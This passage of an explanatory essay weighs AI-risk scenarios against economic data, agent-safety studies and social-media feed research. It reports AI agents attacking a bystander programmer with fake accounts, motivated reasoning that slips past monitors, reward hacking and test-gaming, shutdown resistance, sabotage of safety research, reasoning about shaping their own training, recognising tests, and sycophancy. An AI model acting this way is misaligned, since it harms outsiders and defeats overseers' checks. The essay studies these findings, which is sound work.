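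Even *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within about two and a half years, has turned out less far-fetched than many readers thought. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable parts were happening at about 65% of the predicted speed. A preliminary update in July raised that to 75%. Both men helped write the scenario, but Todd also ranks it among the more accurate forecasts.

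Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this, since their theory does not depend on slow progress in the laboratory. Their prediction that AI would far outperform people, as it does in chess, at "relatively few" real-world mental tasks is harder to defend, because mathematics now looks like another such task. They could reply that mathematics resembles chess because answers are easy to check. Success in mathematics also does not settle their more specific predictions that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

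### An economy that has barely changed

The economic figures fit their theory much better. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much the boom in building data centres has added to GDP. The construction has added only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports, which do not count towards American output. The figure is about 0.6% if the accompanying rise in share prices is included.

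Both numbers measure the effect of spending, not whether AI makes anyone better at their job. A boom in building almost anything would have some effect like this. The economist Furman thinks AI has started to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

American productivity has grown faster recently, but the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the improvement probably reflects causes older than generative AI. They found that adoption was growing quickly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

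Todd and most other forecasters had expected this too. They were wrong about the technology, but they correctly predicted that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### How both can be true

Part of the explanation is that many people use AI, but only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. At either end of the range, AI made the hours in which people used it about 25% more productive.

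According to Todd, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025. If AI still made people 25% more productive on those tasks, and the share of tasks roughly matches the share of working hours, overall productivity would rise by about 1.4%. That is less than half a percentage point a year over the three years since ChatGPT's release, which could easily be too small to distinguish from the economy's normal fluctuations.

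The other part of the explanation is that AI often speeds up work that was not holding things up. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI can do a of those hours k times faster than people can. The new total is:

(100 − a) + a/k

| Hours that AI can take over | Total if AI is 10 times faster | Total if AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82 | 80.2 |
| 80 | 28 | 20.8 |
| 98 | 11.8 | 3.0 |

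In the first row, making AI ten times faster again saves less than two hours. The rest of the project consists of things like meetings, permits and waiting for a supplier, so a much better model might barely shorten it.

The last row shows that AI's effects could be small at first and still become large later. Once AI can do nearly all the work, the same improvement cuts the project from about 12 hours to three. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep a large share of the work, because automation makes the remaining tasks more valuable and creates new ones, such as deciding exactly what the machines should do. People who expect superintelligence think AI will learn those tasks as well. Current productivity figures cannot settle this disagreement. Electricity took 40 years to have large effects, so we would expect a few years of small effects whether AI is an ordinary technology or an extraordinary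 one in its early stages.

The paperclip scenario requires AI to become much more capable, perhaps quickly, but it does not require AI to have changed the economy first. A system could become dangerous inside one company's laboratory while most offices still worked as they did in 2020. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace people throughout society, though this can take decades. Slow adoption would give societies longer to respond, but people may still end up disempowered.

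Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument depends on AI's effects being slow, regardless of how capable it becomes. Their safety argument depends on people staying in control of very capable systems, which neither GDP nor a mathematics test measures.

### The company as a paperclip maximiser

The view that companies are already maximisers does not depend on fast progress or a productivity boom. Elon Musk gave the example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technology companies already want to behave this way, and that they try to grow exponentially and crush their competitors until they have a monopoly. He wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted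 in Salon, *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, 2017).

Another novelist, Charles Stross, made a similar case the same month in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. According to Boing Boing (2017), Stross regards corporations as "slow AIs", machines that people designed to pursue one kind of growth above all moral considerations.

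In *Maximizing paper clips*, the technology writer Mike Loukides (2019) draws on Stross and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. He mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading software went wrong, but he thinks such software is more dangerous when it works properly, because it then pursues only short-term shareholder value. Companies did much the same before they had computers, using "old-fashioned human wetware, collected in conference rooms".

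The comparison is partly apt. Profit is a proxy goal that often matches what people want, since customers pay for things they find useful, but it leaves out externalities such as pollution. It is also hard to change from inside a company, because shareholders may replace a chief executive who stops pursuing it. A company's goal can therefore persist much as the goal of Bostrom's machine does.

Chiang also concluded that the fear of superintelligent AI is a projection, but this does not follow. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that fusion power stations would work much like stars, yet nobody concludes from this that stars are the real fusion power stations and that engineers will never build one. The history also weakens Chiang's claim, because the mathematician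 Wiener worried in 1960 about a factory making too many bottles, and a philosopher made the paperclip story famous.

Yudkowsky replies that companies are made of people, so human abilities limit what they can do. A firm can hire the best chess player in the world, but a thousand employees voting on each move would not play as well as a chess computer. Staff can refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper, and they need clean air as much as anyone else. Governments can fine a company, break it up or close it.

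These limits help explain why no company has covered the Earth in strawberry fields, but they are less reassuring about slower damage. Loukides thinks the pursuit of profit may make the planet uninhabitable before anyone knows how to build a paperclip maximiser. Companies are already warming the climate, even though the people who work for them need to live in it.

The limits would also weaken as companies replaced their staff with AI. A mostly automated firm would have few employees who could refuse an order, and human ability would no longer cap what it could do. Regulators might need AI of their own to understand it. Critch's production web is made up of companies like this.

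## Do development incentives produce AI systems with the wrong goals?

The paperclip story can only happen if companies build agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps) and training gives some of those agents goals that nobody wanted. For years, people could only argue about whether these things would happen. By late 2026, companies were selling agents widely, and researchers had begun to study how the agents misbehave.

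### Do buyers want agents?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that AI could become superhuman at every task without anyone building a superhuman agent. Companies would develop many separate services, each of which would do a bounded job with limited resources and then stop. Someone who wanted a bridge could use one service to produce designs and another to check them for faults, and then choose. Drexler thought customers would have little use for AI systems with broad, long-term goals of their own, just as he had argued that they would have little use for the more dangerous kind of molecular factory.

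Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read and act on it, so it loses to an agent wherever speed matters, as in share trading. Branwen also expected agents to be more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem. A system that makes those choices well should learn faster than one that takes whatever people give it.

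The market has mostly developed as Branwen expected. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes teams of AI agents as pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that the length of the hacking tasks models can finish alone doubles every few months (*Updates on AISI's work*).

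Drexler's bounded services exist too, but companies often build them from the same general models. One AISI investigation tested the model Claude Opus 5 alongside other agents and also used it for two bounded jobs, running the simulations and sorting the results. A customer who buys a limited service may therefore be getting a general agent with restrictions around it, and the service's safety depends partly on what the model does when those restrictions interfere with its task.

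### An attack on a bystander

In July 2026 AISI had several models try to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off their developers' safeguards against hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data transfers. AISI then reviewed 122 runs and found 10 in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI listed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

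In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get in through a real programmer unconnected to the exercise, submitting malicious code to the programmer's project and creating fake accounts to press for its approval. The code was never accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

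During the attack, Mythos 5 described the programmer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the programmer was real and uninvolved. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could do no damage, and separately asked it about the situation.

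After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Most of the other models they tested showed a smaller gap between their answers and their actions, although for some the gap nearly vanished when the researchers changed the question.

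These results weaken the evidence from Thorstad's experiment, in which GPT-4o refused to cure cancer by giving everyone tumours. Mythos 5 also gave sensible answers to direct questions. A model's answers about a plan may not reliably predict what it will do in the middle of a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons that Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the programmer was simulated, and identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. In the most common kind, the model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign of a fake project, although many human programmers keep such a file. In another, it took the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the date was correct. Sometimes the model argued that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the programmer could not be a real outsider. It treated this as a reason to carry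 on, although the lack of authorisation was a good reason to stop.

The invalid arguments all supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. This would link the behaviour directly to what customers pay for, but the researchers had little information about how Anthropic trained the model, so it remains a hypothesis.

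### Eight models, a hundred exercises

To find out whether Mythos 5 was a special case, the same researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model made no attempt, they looked at why it had stopped.

| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason for not trying |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
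| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than the other zero at the bottom. The model mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, and a more capable model would face fewer of them. Two later OpenAI models attacked more often.

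Opus 5.5 held back for a better reason, but it may have detected what the researchers were testing. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and newer Anthropic models did this much more often, so the improvement could come from better values or from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

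In its earlier published assessment, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, which attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's exercises. The test setup may explain part of the difference, because Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with more room. Even so, Anthropic was looking for bad behaviour and seems to have missed much of it.

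Incidents this serious appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four others, in which Claude models broke into real systems after a misconfigured exercise connected them to the internet. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no other case as serious. All these incidents took place in exercises that asked the models to attack something, so they are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary office work.

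At least one well-known case comes from outside a laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted. The agent published a personal attack on him to try to change his mind, as Anthropic (2026) recounts in a post on misbehaving agents.

### Cheating in company

Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task, is much more common than attacks on strangers. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. To see the incentive, suppose that 2% of the tests a developer uses in training are faulty and fail correct work. An honest model can score at most 98%, while a model that cheats can score 100%. Training will then reinforce cheating, and a customer who compares two products by their scores will favour the model that cheats.

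Vaid studied this kind of cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them running on a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test and instructions not to use tricks to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

When the instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The effect was much larger when agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Of these agents, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

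Catching the cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In teams where agents could see one cheat that the system had not labelled as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

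The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But another study in 2026 found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results are weak evidence about which company's models are more honest.

Similar things have happened outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One found a flaw in the automatic checker. The system saved every accepted proof in a shared library. Other agents searching the library for techniques found fraudulent ones, and the team had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

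It is harder to tell how far bad behaviour spreads in such cases. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted cheating agents more than it caused agents to cheat. Vaid's results do not have this weakness, because the experimenter chose which agents saw a cheat.

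### From cheating to worse

Two studies from 2025 suggest that training a model on petty cheating can have much wider effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real Anthropic programming tasks where those methods would work. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. In one test, it tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. Mythos 5 seems to show much the same gap between its answers and its actions.

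In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating on trivial tasks, such as writing a poem. The model then encouraged harm to people and tried to avoid shutdown.

MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated as much as before, but misbehaved much less in other ways. Their explanation, quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), is that models learn from human writing that cheating goes with other kinds of bad conduct, and that permission removes that association. The blogger who quotes them objects that a few words in a prompt do not amount to a fix. The added line doesn't help a customer who wanted honest work, but its effect suggests that what a model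 learns from cheating depends on what the cheating appears to show about the model, which developers can try to influence.

More worryingly, a model might try to influence its own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports traces of this, found in a routine review at the safety organisation Apollo Research. Without being prompted, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it considered this when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate efforts to earn reward during training.

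In the reported examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. The same reasoning could help a model keep a bad goal by behaving well until training was over. Bostrom predicted that a capable machine would protect its goals, and GLM-5.3 produced the reasoning this requires without being asked to. However, the examples show only occasional reasoning in one model, which is far from a successful plan.

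### Does this look like a maximiser?

Most of the evidence points to systems that try too hard to finish their tasks. Anthropic was similarly "fairly confident" that Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5 that also took some alarming shortcuts, was trying to solve users' problems by unwanted means and was not pursuing hidden goals, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the company's findings. The companion notes, *Section 4a*, add that a special round of tests before the company's staff began using the model found no coherent misaligned goals. Those tests also missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model, so they are weaker evidence against such goals than they might seem.

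An AI system trying to keep a bad goal would have good reason to sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four advanced models the chance to do so while working as coding assistants. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research. But in later tests, Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way at about twice the rate of an earlier Claude model, and UK AISI warned that models might behave differently when they recognise a test.

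Researchers have also looked for instrumental goals directly. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a simple task and arranged for the computer to shut down before the models finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown, up to 97% of the time in certain versions of the test. But when Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version, they found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task. The models had apparently treated staying on as part of the task, which is a kind of instrumental reasoning. A paperclip maximiser, however, would resist shutdown even if the instructions were clear.

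*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, asks whether models' errors are even consistent enough to count as the pursuit of a wrong goal. It divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a system's error that stays the same each time, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high has only bias. If it read 2 kg too high half the time and 2 kg too low the other half, its average squared error would be the same, but all of it would come from variance. A paperclip maximiser would be like the scale that always reads too high, because all its mistakes would push the world in the same direction.

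Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models became more consistent on easy tasks, but often not on hard ones. The researchers concluded that future failures might look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

Other work finds more consistency in models' preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better. Some of the rankings placed certain people's lives above others'. The two findings are compatible, because a model can express consistent preferences in a questionnaire and still act incoherently in a long task. Given the Mythos 5 replays, though, it would be rash to assume that the preferences a model expresses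 in a questionnaire control what it does.

The invalid arguments that Mythos 5 produced are a problem for the comparison with industrial accidents. They varied from run to run, but all favoured continuing the attack, so they count as bias in the relevant sense. A model could use erratic methods and still consistently keep pursuing the same goal.

The paperclip story requires a goal that lasts beyond the task, which these experiments mostly don't show. In one of Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. The figure fell to 39% when a fresh copy of the model took over with only the first agent's notes, so the habit depended mainly on the conversation. Such a system can do harm whenever someone gives it a hard task and enough access, but it has no goal of its own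 that carries over from one day to the next.

### The reliability gap

The philosopher Gus Skorburg argues in *The Case Against Doom* (October 2026) that the unreliability of AI systems protects people against a takeover for now. The arithmetic behind an argument of this kind is simple. If a plan has n steps, each step works with probability p, and any failure ruins the plan, the chance of success is pⁿ:

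| Chance that each step works | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Defeating humanity would presumably take many steps, and people would try to stop each one. The attack by Mythos 5 needed only one person to approve its code, and it did not get that approval.

The table also shows how the protection could disappear. Each time developers cut the failure rate by a factor of ten, a plan ten times as long becomes equally feasible. Real agents do better than the formula suggests, because they can notice a mistake and try again, and someone can run thousands of copies. Customers want reliability most and will pay little for an agent that ruins one job in three, so companies will work hard to reduce failures whether or not they have solved the problem of giving agents the right goals.

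In the meantime, people can learn from failed attempts. AISI changed its security after the July incident, and another thought experiment might not have prompted it to do so. But these lessons are most useful while models are not capable enough to succeed, and nobody knows how long that will last.

### What training can repair

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that the effects of some training carry over to very different situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test, in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves instead of giving advice. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

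The same study shows how a developer could mistake a better test score for better behaviour. Training the models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores, but not their behaviour in separate audits. The test score had become a proxy goal for the developer, much as passing a visible test is for a programming agent. A company under pressure to release a product might easily settle for the better score.

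Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was more cautious in the team's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the contrast between Mythos 5's answers and its actions. The evidence suggests that developers can train better behaviour, but it doesn't give them a reliable way to tell how widely the improvement holds.

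### Which faults are worth fixing?

Companies do have commercial reasons to fix misbehaviour. An agent that deletes a customer's files can lose the company that customer, and one that attacks a stranger can bring bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) reports in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved early internal versions. Anthropic described the final version as "greatly improved", though not completely free of reckless and deceptive behaviour. The rate of attempted attacks in AISI's exercises also fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Even if part of that fall came from the newer model recognising the test, Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite it as a case of a company responding to a visible fault.

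Companies are under less pressure to correct misbehaviour that looks like success. A customer whose agent has cheated on a test sees finished work and a passing result. The fault may appear months later, in a program that someone else has to repair. The company that sold the agent has little reason to spend money looking for such faults if its rivals do not, especially when a more honest agent would report more often that it could not do the job.

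The harm may also fall on people who are not customers. Neither the programmer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive nor the matplotlib volunteer was a customer of Anthropic or a party to the test. Harm to such people is an externality for the developer unless courts, regulators or bad publicity penalise the developer for it, which can happen only after somebody discovers the harm.

Motivated reasoning makes misbehaviour harder to detect. Companies use automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of bad intent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. If training rewards finished tasks and penalises only the misbehaviour that monitors recognise, a model that sincerely concludes that its shortcut is harmless will earn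 the reward and avoid the penalty.

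## Do advertising and engagement targets capture attention?

A social media feed can hold people's attention without giving them what they want, just as an AI agent can pass its tests without doing the job. In both cases, somebody rewarded what was easy to count. Feeds are a useful test of the slow scenarios because researchers can take them away from some people and see what changes, which they can't do with most of the changes involved in gradual disempowerment.

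### How a feed chooses

Most social media apps are free because advertisers pay for them. An advertisement earns money only if someone sees it or clicks on it, so ten more minutes of scrolling are worth something to the company whether or not the user enjoyed them.

To get those minutes, the company uses a ranking system that predicts what each user will do with each post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, explain that Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. One simple way to turn such predictions into a ranking is to give each action some points and multiply them by its probability:

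score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(reply) + 10 × P(linger)

These points are invented, and so are the probabilities for the following two posts:

| Post | Like | Reply | Linger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guide to fixing a bicycle | 10% | 1% | 3% | 0.50 |
| An insult to the reader's political party | 5% | 6% | 4% | 1.05 |

The insult is shown first because its score is about twice as high, although the reader is only half as likely to like it. Ranking posts this way can promote quarrels even if nobody at the company wants them.

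The reader's response becomes training data. If she replies angrily to an insult, the system will predict more replies to insults and show her more of them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that her later choices may then reflect what she always wanted, what the feed has shown her, or both. People who write posts adapt too. The paper cites research in which users who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later.

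A company could show posts in chronological order instead, but it would lose some of its users' time and the advertising revenue that comes with it. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent longer on the platform when posts were ranked by engagement. A competitor can also offer the same people a feed that they find harder to stop using.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Engagement is a proxy goal, and often a reasonable one, since people tend to finish videos they like. But people also look at things they don't like, such as car crashes. A feed can therefore do well on engagement while something it doesn't measure gets worse, as with the hospital that counted its patients but not how carefully it treated them.

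To see how far the two come apart, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference that the engagement ranking made, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings usually vary:

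| What participants rated | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the engagement feed slightly more. The main exception was politics, where it selected angrier tweets that they wanted less. The researchers had expected the feed to make readers happier and less angry, because companies also want people to come back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

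Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. The resulting feed was calmer, but largely because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A feed that gave people what they asked for might therefore be more pleasant without being better for democracy, though the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person, half of them from the engagement ranking.

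More recent experiments have looked for better ways to ask people what they want from a feed. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed people and built feeds from their answers. Participants preferred the new feed to a baseline 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference otherwise. When people instead set out their wishes through a structured manual method, the split was nearly even, at 33% to 28%. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a survey of each user's values to reorder posts that Twitter's engagement feed had already selected. A company could add this step to its existing system.

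Companies therefore have some practical alternatives, but they may not adopt them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, found that ranking by stated preferences was promising, but attributed the gap partly to the economic incentives behind engagement ranking and to how little users can do to change it.

### What happens when people log off

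If feeds seriously harmed most users, people should feel much better without them. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) summarises an experiment in which the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues assigned 580 people to leave Facebook for four weeks and compared them with 1,081 others. Those who left spent more time with friends and family, watched more television and reported greater well-being. They used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

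*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test, run in the weeks before the 2020 American election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid about a quarter of them to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for one, so that everyone had the experience of leaving. They then asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

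Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations (SD), and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. If scores follow a bell curve, the Facebook effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The average psychological treatment in one large review improved emotional state by 0.27 SD, more than four times the Facebook effect.

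But effects can vary widely between people even when the average is small. An average gain of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everybody felt slightly better, or that six people in 100 improved by a whole standard deviation while the other 94 stayed the same. Allcott and colleagues found signs that the Facebook effect came mostly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but they had not planned these comparisons. Li and colleagues describe a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others and little change for the rest.

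Phone data from the 2020 experiment show that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore compares Instagram with the apps that replaced it, and provides little evidence about the effects of less screen time. It also supports the argument about competition, because the minutes one company loses seem to go largely to other apps.

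Changing the feed had even less effect on political attitudes. During the same election, Andrew Guess and colleagues altered what Facebook and Instagram users saw and, according to Milli and colleagues, found no significant effect on how users felt about the opposing party between two weeks and three months later. In a related experiment, reshared posts spread political news but did not detectably affect beliefs or opinions. These results do not contradict the Twitter study, which measured people's feelings immediately after each tweet, because irritation may fade.

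Correlational studies add a little to this evidence. The World Happiness Report (2026) found that in Latin America, using platforms designed for keeping in touch was associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms with algorithmic feeds tended to be associated with less. This is consistent with algorithmic ranking causing some of the harm. But unhappiness may also lead people to scroll more, and when Allcott and colleagues applied standard correlational methods to their own data, the results differed from their experimental results in unpredictable directions.

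### Chatbots that agree with you

A chatbot writes something new for each user, while a feed can only choose among existing posts. Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the preferred kind. If people enjoy hearing that they are right, this training will reward agreement as well as accuracy, and sometimes instead of accuracy. Li and colleagues describe research which found that such training can favour answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones.

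Optimising for an approval score is enough to produce this flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, even without an advertiser or a company that wants people to chat for longer. Sycophantic replies can do harm even when they look kind. Li and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer acknowledges her distress and offers a plausible interpretation. After a month of these answers, she may find it harder to consider other explanations.

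A chatbot's memory could make this worse. The chatbot could begin with explanations she had accepted before, and if it also helped with her work and shopping, it would have a lot of information about what worried her. It could answer her particular objections, while a feed can only show her another post. Li and colleagues call this "feedback-loop tightening" and present it as a hypothesis.

No study that Li and colleagues cite shows the whole loop, in which flattery brings people back, they reveal more, and the chatbot uses what it has learned to steer them, but there is evidence for parts of it. In one three-week experiment, repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. In another study, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponents was very persuasive in debates compared with human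 opponents, though Li and colleagues note that this does not establish a separate effect of the personal information.

### Companions and loneliness

Some people use chatbots mainly for company. In November 2026 the pollster Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and that they were lonelier than those who had not. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so most companion users must have had one too.

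The survey cannot show whether companions make people lonely, as its authors acknowledge. Even if companions had no effect on loneliness, users could be much more likely to be lonely than non-users if lonely people were more likely to try them. Suppose that 30 out of 100 young people are lonely, and that 15 of them use a companion, as do 18 of the other 70. That makes 33 users, as in the survey. Of these users, 45% are lonely, compared with 22% of everyone else.

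*Social Junk Food* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that has the same problem. People who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. But the low well-being may have come first, since people whose lives are going badly have more to confide.

SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment led by the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li with nearly 300 first-year students. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted to an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became measurably less lonely. The companion did no better than the journal, though apparently no worse. Other research has found that people feel less lonely just after using a companion, so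 the relief may be real but brief.

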